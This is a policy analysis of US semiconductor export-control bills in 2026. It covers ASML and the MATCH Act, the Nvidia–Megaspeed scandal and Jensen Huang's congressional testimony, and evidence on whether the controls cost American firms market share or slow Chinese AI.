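ASML told investors that China would supply about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, down from 36 percent in 2024. In October the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported that the bill put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If $9 billion were 20 percent of revenue, then

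$9 billion ÷ 0.20 = $45 billion

ASML's total revenue would have to be about $45 billion, so the estimate appears to include nearly all of the company's Chinese business. That would be close to the worst case, in which ASML could not sell new machines or service old ones.

JP Morgan was less pessimistic, cutting its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). It expected Chinese demand for ASML's less advanced tools to dry up if the restrictions took effect. The cut is about half of China's current share of ASML's revenue, so the bank may have assumed that some Chinese sales would continue or that customers elsewhere would replace part of them.

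Tokyo Electron got 44 percent of its revenue from China in 2024, an even larger share than ASML did. Nikon and Canon, which make lithography machines in Japan, would face the same restrictions.

### The Dutch campaign

The Dutch government lobbied repeatedly in Washington. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that ministers were there in late June for the second time in a short period. That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. Darroch reports that the government hoped membership would persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions.

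Dutch criticism of the MATCH Act became blunter. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The next day, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

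Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own commercial interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately affect European companies. Several ministers complained by video to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer.

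They may have been talking to the wrong branch of government. A senior European official said the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Sjoerdsma planned to meet members of Congress as well as officials when he returned to Washington in the second week of December. By then, the bill had been cleared for inclusion in the defence bill.

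### Can Washington force allies to cooperate?

After the November meeting, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He added that European controls were effective and had no leakage. That may be true of the products Europe has chosen to control, but the American complaint is mostly about sales that are legal under Dutch and Japanese law.

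The dispute is partly about which government decides on export licences. Under the committee text, a Dutch licence could replace an American one if Dutch controls had the same practical effect. But the US could reimpose its own controls if it thought the Dutch had become too lenient in granting licences, so the Dutch government would still process applications but lose much of its discretion.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* raised concerns about the bill's breadth and its effect on cooperation with allies. The United States needs Dutch and Japanese officials to investigate diversions, share information about customers and enforce the rules on their own companies, and it cannot easily make them do this well. The bill would also give foreign toolmakers a stronger reason to "design out" American parts, a risk SIA had warned of in 2023, although ASML could not quickly replace its Californian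 light sources.

Supporters can point out that pressure worked in 2024, when the Dutch took over licensing of two older ASML models 11 months after BIS had brought them under US control. But that dispute concerned only sales to advanced fabs, while the MATCH Act covers far more equipment and gives the Dutch less than half as long to respond.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who favours limits on China, also said the bill was too broad, needed amending and might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

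## The Nvidia inquiries and the defence bill, November and December 2026

In late September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House, which had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, to help them remove or weaken the three export-control bills. By December 3, congressional leaders had cleared all three for the final defence bill. In the weeks between, Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over reports of an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for China, returned with President Trump's support, and testified to Congress. The woman was a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner in Singapore that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips, so the reports raised questions about how Nvidia checks its customers as well as about Huang.

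### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited in Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang resigns amid spy affair row* (2026). In 2025 the company was accused of illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore said it was investigating. Megaspeed replied that December that there was "no evidence" of such exports. By then Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, later testified that he had ordered the block in October 2025.

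In October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had found a close relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. (The two are not related.) Trump said on November 8 that the FBI was investigating. China denied trying to ensnare Jensen Huang, and Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that the relationship had compromised national security or company secrets.

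Later official statements were more cautious. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026). The article also reported that the FBI, in recent briefings, had assessed that US intelligence did not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, so it has a reason to choose assessments that favour her.

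By early December, no public finding had settled whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, which matters more for export policy than the separate question of whether Alice Huang was a spy. Megaspeed said on November 12 that it took its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with BIS. It had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A census could show whether the chips are where Megaspeed says they are, but not who has been using them over the internet.

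### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on November 12, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. On the company's earnings call five days later, the new board chair, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring him back. According to China Money Network (2026), Trump said on November 20 that he wanted Huang to get a second chance. Dan Meuser, a Pennsylvania Republican in Congress, opposed Huang's return because of how he had handled chip sales to China. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said Huang's return should depend on whether he had known of any smuggling.

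Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Huang on November 23. The company said its directors had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and were confident that his return posed no national security risk. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump took credit for the decision and wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" there was "any risk" to national security. His statement did not address whether Nvidia had followed export law. On December 3, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

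Both statements came while the board's inquiry was still open and after The Wall Street Journal had reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors.

Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. The directors had commercial reasons to reverse themselves, since Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, and the shares rose by about a third on the day he returned. But the directors also knew that the administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad, and that would have made its advice hard to ignore.

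The board also changed how Nvidia oversees exports. A new committee of independent directors will supervise trade compliance and national security risks, and a new chief compliance officer will report to another board committee. Huang told Congress that Teter had previously been responsible for export compliance, customer checks and contacts with the government, which meant that the same person had to stop doubtful sales and argue Nvidia's case to officials.

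### What Huang said about smuggling

Leaders of the House Foreign Affairs and China committees questioned Huang under oath on December 1, in a closed session that lasted more than 11 hours. They questioned Teter the next day, and Huang appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 1 he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republicans. Two days later he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported that he said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to server makers.

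Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting or would divert them to China. That could be true even if smuggling is widespread, because Nvidia often does not deal directly with the companies that end up with its chips. Andy Kim, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, asked about cloud companies that rent computing power to users who might have links to China's military. Huang replied that those users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem.

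This makes a company's own checks important, and the testimony did not show that Nvidia's were very thorough. Teter said he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips in 2025 as a sign of smuggling. He also indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that supply Southeast Asia that it had recently blocked sales to companies in Alice Huang's network. Without that warning, a server maker could have kept supplying a company that Nvidia had cut off.

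The House Republicans said Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries or why the sales had stopped. The chief executive of a company as large as Nvidia might well not know such details about an ordinary customer, but Huang had dealt with Megaspeed personally. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), he and two senior Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer in 2025 to discuss Singapore's investigation of her.

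Teter said he understood that Nvidia executives wanted him to find out what was happening with Megaspeed. He raised it with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to the bureau's enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. When lawmakers asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". This was the suspicion of a colleague who had been unhappy about Huang's reinstatement. The committee's summary contains no evidence that the approach affected the investigation.

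### Chinese companies and the H200 conditions

Teter's most important testimony for export policy concerned the H200. Around early 2026, he said, Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for selling the chip to China. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits into one position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call with officials from several US departments.

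The committee's Republicans headed this account "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write U.S. National Security Conditions", but the testimony they describe shows only that the companies proposed changes. The summary omits which changes they wanted and whether BIS accepted any. BIS also had a practical reason to consult them, because Chinese customers were waiting to see the conditions before ordering, and a condition that no buyer would accept would have stopped the sales.

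Even so, the buyers were commenting on rules meant to restrict their use of the chips, and they had an American company to put their case to the officials who would review the licences. Lobbying disclosure reports would not have revealed this.

Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as facilitators for H200 sales. When lawmakers asked him about reports that the two might be fronts for smuggling, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters under the January rule because exporters must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, and they cannot reliably confirm this if an approved internet company can pass its chips to anyone else in China.

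### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for smaller overseas cloud companies on November 30, the day before Huang's House interview. Huang told senators that the software helps verify a chip's identity and location beyond Nvidia's immediate customers. He added that some customers and countries might not accept it. The requirement covers only one type of customer, and Nvidia could change it at any time unless a law made it mandatory.

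The requirement also weakened an industry objection to the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democrat, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account became easier to believe a few weeks later, when Nvidia decided to make some customers use its tracking software. The association also represents smaller chip firms, which might find tracking harder than Nvidia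 does.

### Pressure on Howard Lutnick

Elizabeth Warren told the Senate hearing that the main questions were how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The second question was directed at the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick.

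Lawmakers criticised Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a major trade blacklist and because they doubted that the government was properly overseeing Nvidia's exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Two people told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms by the end of November.

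The Senate Banking Committee wanted Lutnick and Kessler to testify in early December. John Kennedy, who had skipped Huang's meeting with Republican senators a year earlier, asked for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to testify with them. According to press reports, Lutnick and Bessent had disagreed over chip exports, so questioning them together would make it harder for each to blame the other. The committee later authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

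### Tim Scott clears the bills

The scandal increased congressional leaders' public support for the bills. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus" in Congress. Lawmakers were by then promoting four bills. The fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House in January. It did not go forward with the other three, but AI OVERWATCH by then included language on the same problem.

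The bills' supporters still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. His committee handles export controls in the Senate, and negotiators on the defence bill usually seek agreement from a committee's leaders before adding a measure in its area. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, and Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported all three. On December 3, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Scott gave the last approval needed, Faisal reported. A year earlier, Bloomberg Law had reported that lawmakers were leaving the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defence bill.

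Huang's public testimony therefore came too late to affect Scott's decision, though Scott would have known about the House interviews. The bills had also made much of their progress before the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three by the end of April, and senators had put them in their defence package in July. The remaining obstacle had been the White House, and the scandal made it riskier for Republican leaders to side with Nvidia.

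### What Huang and the White House said about the bills

Jim Banks, who had championed the GAIN AI Act, asked Huang about that defeat at the hearing. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. The $5 million figure is Banks's and cannot be confirmed from disclosure reports.

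Huang's position on the new measures remained vague. In his House interview, he had accepted that the country needed to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules for advanced chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). But he told Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allowed it. Someone with both views could accept a ban on Blackwell sales but dislike a 30-day congressional review of each H200 licence.

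The White House's position was also unclear. Its officials gave congressional staff feedback on the export-control measures in late October, before Huang resigned, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. That suggests they were at least discussing terms, after opposing the measures in the summer. On December 3 a White House spokesman, Matthew Middleton, said the administration had consistently held that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators and not to "Chinese shell companies". His statement is consistent with a Blackwell ban, since Trump was already refusing to allow those sales, but it does not endorse congressional review, chip tracking or the MATCH Act.

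Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace (*Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wanted more military spending and money for the Iran war. That is probably right, but Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and supports tighter controls, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

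On December 4, negotiators expected to release the defence bill within days. John Moolenaar and Brian Mast published the transcript of Huang's interview that evening and urged Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. Both chambers still had to vote on the final bill, and Trump had to decide whether to sign it.

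## Do export controls cost market share and help Huawei?

The industry opposed the three bills by arguing, much as it had since 2020, that controls reduce American companies' sales and therefore their research, while Huawei takes their Chinese customers and uses the money to catch up.

Nvidia's sales to China fell after April 2025, but Beijing caused much of the decline, and Nvidia's research budget kept growing quickly. Chinese chip designers have won a larger share of their home market, but they produce far less computing power than Nvidia does. The evidence is consistent with the China hawks' claim that controls hold back Chinese AI, but also with several other explanations.

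### Nvidia's sales to China

The table shows Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. The revenue figures come from Nvidia's annual and quarterly accounts, and the annual research spending figures come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

| Fiscal year | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share | Research spending | Research as share of revenue |
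|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion | 14.2% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion | 9.9% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion | 8.6% |
| 2027, first half | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% | $13.4 billion | 7.5% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in fiscal 2025, when the 2023 limits were in force and the company was selling the H20. China's share of total revenue hardly changed, so the limits on chip performance did not stop Nvidia's Chinese business from keeping pace with the rest of the company. The share fell by half the next year, after Washington required a licence for the H20 and Beijing told companies to avoid it.

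One way to estimate the loss is to assume that Chinese revenue would otherwise have kept growing as fast as revenue elsewhere. Outside China, Nvidia's revenue rose from $105.4 billion in fiscal 2025 to $196.3 billion in fiscal 2026, so

$25.0 billion × 196.3 ÷ 105.4 ≈ $46.6 billion

$46.6 billion − $19.7 billion ≈ $27 billion

The $46.6 billion is close to Jensen Huang's $50 billion estimate of Nvidia's total opportunity in China in 2025. The missing $27 billion is about an eighth of what Nvidia earned that year.

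That estimate of what the US licence requirement cost is probably too high. Nvidia was short of chips for most of the year, and some of the production it could not sell in China went to customers elsewhere. Beijing was also turning sales away. But the estimate's baseline is a year when Nvidia could offer China only weakened chips, and Nvidia might have sold more with no controls at all.

The revenue figures are also a poor guide to how many chips reach China. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia recorded $7.9 billion from customers headquartered there, twice as much as a year earlier, but its licensed H200 and H20 shipments to China came to less than $0.9 billion. Gaming cards cannot plausibly explain the other $7 billion, because Nvidia's worldwide revenue from all chips used outside data centres was only $7.2 billion. Nvidia assigns each sale to the country where the direct customer is headquartered,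 and warns that the goods may go elsewhere. Much of the money probably came from Chinese server makers supplying customers in other countries, so China's 7 percent share overstates what Nvidia sells inside China. This does not suggest that the sales were illegal.

Investors seem to have little reason to worry about the Chinese market in the short term. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. Revenue was $115.8 billion, and the $2.4 billion of licensed Chinese sales accounted for less than a third of the difference. Nvidia expects $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, again assuming no such sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

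No other non-Chinese chip designer has used the controls to overtake Nvidia, as Tokyo Electron could overtake Lam when Lam lost a customer. AMD faces the same American rules as Nvidia. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's performance lead, but not by enough to cause a major shift in the market.

### Has research suffered?

Nvidia's research spending more than doubled between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. It fell as a share of revenue only because revenue grew even faster. If Nvidia had earned the missing $27 billion and spent the same 8.6 percent of it on research, it would have added

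0.086 × $27 billion ≈ $2.3 billion

to a budget of $18.5 billion. Even this assumes that a lack of money was limiting Nvidia's research. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share repurchases, half as much again as it had spent on research in all of fiscal 2026. A company with that much spare cash can pay for any research project it thinks worthwhile.

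Nvidia has been unusually lucky, and other firms might have been hurt more. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a list of leading chip stocks, as of September 2024. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, a former visiting fellow at the think tank, read the companies' earnings calls to find which of them said the controls had affected them. He then compared research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after each set of controls.

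| Change from the two years before to the two years after | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending, after the 2019 Huawei listing | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent filings, after the 2019 Huawei listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending, after the October 2022 rule | +68% | +27% |

Patents take 18 months to become public, so Schumacher could not yet count filings after the 2022 rule. He gave each company equal weight, which kept the largest ones from dominating the averages. He also found no case after the Huawei listing in which managers told investors that the controls had reduced innovation. Executives tend to reassure investors, but during the same years their trade groups were warning Washington of serious harm.

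The 68 percent figure does not mean that controls are good for research, because the 2022 rule applied to companies that make AI chips and the tools for producing them, just before those companies enjoyed an enormous boom. Schumacher himself gives the boom as one explanation, along with government subsidies. The study also chose its companies from a 2024 index, which might no longer include a firm that had shrunk badly after the controls. The study is good evidence that research at the leading companies did not collapse, but it can't show how much more they would have done without the controls.

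### What the New York Fed economists found

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, found more damage. It examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers were placed on the Entity List or one of two other Commerce Department lists. Its share-price analysis covers 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. Around the announcements, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent more than wider market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion.

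The economists also compared suppliers' accounts with those of similar-sized firms in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. The affected suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment fell, and banks tightened lending to them. Over the next three years, they did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones.

The affected suppliers also lost business that the government had not asked them to give up. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers than comparable firms did, and the effect remained when the economists left out customers on the lists. Suppliers may have feared that an unlisted customer would resell their products to a listed one or be listed next.

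These results support the industry's claim about lost sales, but they are limited evidence about AI chips because most of the events took place before the October 2022 rule and most of the listed Chinese firms were in telecommunications, transport and electronics. The $130 billion is a change in the companies' market value over about a month, not lost revenue.

The economists' analysis of company accounts could make the harm look larger because it left out 17 of the 156 cases, those in which the customer's first listing was not the one that hit the supplier's shares hardest. They report that including those cases gave similar but noisier results. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025) again found that suppliers' shares fell immediately, but it adds little independent confirmation because it looked at the same type of listing.

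The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Schumacher measured research at leading companies, while the New York Fed economists measured sales, profits and jobs at a wider range of suppliers. The economists found no significant fall in capital spending, which suggests that the affected firms did not give up on long-term investment even though they cut staff. A medium-sized supplier can be badly hurt when its biggest customer is put on an export control list, even while research across the industry keeps growing.

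### The 2020 forecast against the record

Boston Consulting Group (2020) forecast that American chip firms would lose $36 billion a year if the Entity List restrictions stayed, and $83 billion a year under a complete ban. Washington kept the restrictions and added many more, but it never imposed a complete ban.

American chip revenue has not shrunk. The forecast started from $226 billion in 2018 for all American chip firms together. In the four quarters to October 2026, Nvidia alone took in

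$68.1 billion + $81.6 billion + $96.2 billion + $115.8 billion ≈ $362 billion

Revenue would very likely have been higher still without the restrictions, since chip firms have plainly lost some Chinese sales. But the study's main warning was that losing those sales would start a decline, with companies spending less on research, making worse products and then losing customers elsewhere. That decline never began, because AI developers' spending replaced the lost Chinese revenue many times over. The warning would deserve more attention if that spending collapsed.

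The U.S. Chamber of Commerce used the $83 billion figure and added that 124,000 people would lose their jobs. Boston Consulting Group had forecast 37,000 job losses in the chip industry, so the Chamber was apparently counting jobs in other industries too. The Chamber also estimated that losing 13 percent of market share would cost American companies $95 billion in 2027, which is less than Nvidia now earns in a quarter.

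The industry's allies have kept making forecasts of this kind. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, modelled the effects of American chipmakers losing access to Chinese commercial markets. Like the 2020 study, it predicts that lower revenue would lead to less research. That depends on income limiting a company's research, which it clearly didn't for Nvidia in 2026.

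### How much can Huawei make?

Huawei does not publish production figures for its AI chips, so any comparison depends on outside estimates. The H100 makes a convenient unit. It performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Huawei's Ascend 910C about 780 trillion, so

780 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.79

One 910C is worth roughly four-fifths of an H100 in raw computing power. If the 200,000 AI chips that BIS gave as Huawei's upper limit for 2025 had all been 910Cs, its output would have been

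200,000 × 0.79 = 158,000 H100 equivalents

The 2026 production figures in this table are IFP's estimates, converted from B300s to H100 equivalents. A B300 performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so the high estimate for Huawei of 160,000 B300s becomes 400,000 H100 equivalents.

| | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2025, upper limit | 158,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026, low estimate | 155,000 |
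| Huawei's output in 2026, high estimate | 400,000 |
| American companies' output in 2026 | 17.2 million |
| H200s licensed for China and sold in the quarter to October 2026 | about 96,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |

The choice of unit affects these numbers. A B300 can do 4-bit arithmetic, which an H100 cannot, and by total processing performance (TPP) it counts as about 3.5 H100s. Using that figure would raise all the 2026 production estimates by 40 percent but leave Huawei's share at 1 to 2 percent. Raw speed also leaves out memory, software and electricity use.

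Even if Huawei made three times as many chips as IFP's high estimate, it would produce only about 7 percent as much computing power as American companies. The licensed H200s that Nvidia sold in one quarter had between 25 and 60 percent as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

Chinese designers have nonetheless gained market share. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that domestic suppliers would have 50 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Both figures suggest a shift toward domestic suppliers, but they don't fit together well, because if Nvidia had really been shut out, other foreign companies would have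 to supply the remaining half. TrendForce may have expected more imports than Beijing allowed.

The industry is right that Huawei and its Chinese rivals gain customers when Nvidia leaves. But half of a market that is short of chips can be a small amount of computing power, and Huawei could not serve many more customers in 2025 because it could not make enough chips. The controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory are meant to keep its output limited, even as the chip controls increase demand for its products. The industry's argument would become much stronger if Chinese factories learned to produce good chips in large numbers without foreign tools, because Huawei could then supply the customers it gained.

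### Controls or Beijing's own policy?

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so American controls cannot explain all of the growth of Chinese suppliers. China evidently can take over a market without them, as it has begun to do with ordinary chips made with older processes, which Washington mostly leaves Chinese companies free to buy. CSIS reports that Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now accounts for about half of the world total.

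The comparison is imperfect because controls on one product can affect purchases of another. According to CSIS, Chinese companies buy domestic versions of ordinary chips partly to protect themselves against future restrictions, and also because of government pressure and the improving quality of Chinese chips.

There is more direct evidence that controls cause some buyers to switch suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies formed relationships with new Chinese suppliers to make up for lost American ones, and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, cites a study claiming that controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more "high-quality innovations". That study ends before the AI chip rules, and a company that can develop its own version of a component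 may still be unable to develop a competitive AI processor.

Sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 come closest to testing whether export controls cost American companies market share in AI chips. Washington relaxed its restrictions in the summer of 2025 and again that December. Sales should have recovered if American controls had been the main obstacle, but Beijing discouraged or blocked most of the purchases. Chinese policy therefore better explains most of the H20 and H200 revenue that Nvidia failed to earn after August 2025 than American policy does.

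Nvidia's supporters can reply that Beijing acted this way because it had learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. This is plausible, because Washington allowed the H20, restricted it and allowed it again within about 18 months, which gave Chinese officials good reason to doubt its next promise. But if so, lifting the controls does not undo the damage, and the argument is weaker as a case for selling chips in 2026 than it was for leaving sales alone in 2022. The controls probably sped up a policy that China was going to pursue anyway, though nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much.

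### Has selling chips kept China on American software?

The Trump administration defended the H20 and H200 sales mainly by saying that they would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's CUDA software, which would slow Huawei down.

Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's products, as the unofficial prices of H200 servers show. Existing software is one reason, but the H200 is also a better chip than most of the alternatives.

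It is much less clear that the sales have slowed those alternatives. Huawei launched its first Ascend processor for training AI models in 2019, when Nvidia could sell any of its chips to China, and kept improving the line while Nvidia's Chinese revenue rose to $25 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service notes that American chip sales before 2018 brought in revenue but also "allowed China to develop some competitive capabilities". Huawei was short of factory capacity in 2025, so another 100,000 Nvidia H20s would have taken few sales from it, though they might have drawn away some experienced users who could have helped it improve its software.

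Beijing has also found a way to get American chips without giving up those users. In the summer of 2026, it reportedly wanted companies to reserve their H200s for training and run their models on Chinese chips, which would still leave Huawei a large protected market in which to improve its products. Allowing H200 sales doesn't give Washington control over what else Chinese companies buy.

Some evidence suggests that restrictions push Chinese developers towards technology that foreigners cannot cut off. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues counted how often developers "forked" software projects related to language models, meaning they made their own copy of the code to work on. Around major American policy announcements, forks of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012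 for projects associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls.

This association could have other causes. Chinese developers were releasing popular models during the same years, and Beijing was promoting open-source software. The researchers also measured interest in open AI models, not a move from CUDA to Huawei's platform. Chinese developers can run open Chinese models on Nvidia chips, and they also used American open models extensively. But if the pattern reflects the controls, it supports the industry's broader point that restrictions encourage people to find alternatives to American technology.

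### Do the controls hold back Chinese AI?

China hawks accept that controls cost companies money but argue that they are worthwhile because they keep Chinese AI behind. The gap between the two countries' models is small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the performance gap fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Those figures predate the H20 restriction, and a percentage difference in test scores is also hard to interpret because the last few points may be the hardest to gain. Anthropic's May 2026 estimate that American models led by at least several months is more useful.

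A simple calculation shows why several months is less than one might expect. The computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months. Suppose American developers have eight times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and nothing else matters. Eight is three doublings, so the Chinese developers should be

3 × 6 = 18 months

behind. If the real gap is shorter, something must be making up the difference.

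Distillation is one possible explanation, because it gives a Chinese developer some of the benefit of computation that somebody else paid for. It could keep the gap small even if the controls worked perfectly. A developer that relied on distillation would also find it hard to take the lead, since it would need a better model to copy.

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer chips. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted their attention, relative to American researchers, towards methods that save computation. These include compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by changing only a small share of their parameters. DeepSeek had already shown what careful engineering could achieve despite the H800's slower links. A third explanation is smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres. Hawks prefer this explanation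 because it suggests that better enforcement would widen the gap.

Following is also easier than leading under any export policy, because a developer that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments that led to it.

These explanations have very different implications, but all of them predict a small gap, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of whether the controls have worked. Signs of a chip shortage are more informative, and there are plenty. Executives at DeepSeek and Tencent have complained about a lack of chips, buyers are paying very high prices for H200 servers, and researchers are working on ways to save computation. The controls have clearly helped make computing power scarce in China, but it is uncertain how much worse this has made Chinese models.

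The effect is likely to be larger on things a developer cannot copy from a rival, such as the number of customers it can serve. Releasing a model's weights partly solves that problem, because other people then run the model on their own chips. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, although US patents hardly mention them. If scarce chips encouraged Chinese companies to release their models, the controls may have helped those models spread abroad, which the hawks did not intend. But Chinese policy documents were already encouraging open and collaborative innovation in 2015, so this too would probably have happened to some extent without the controls.

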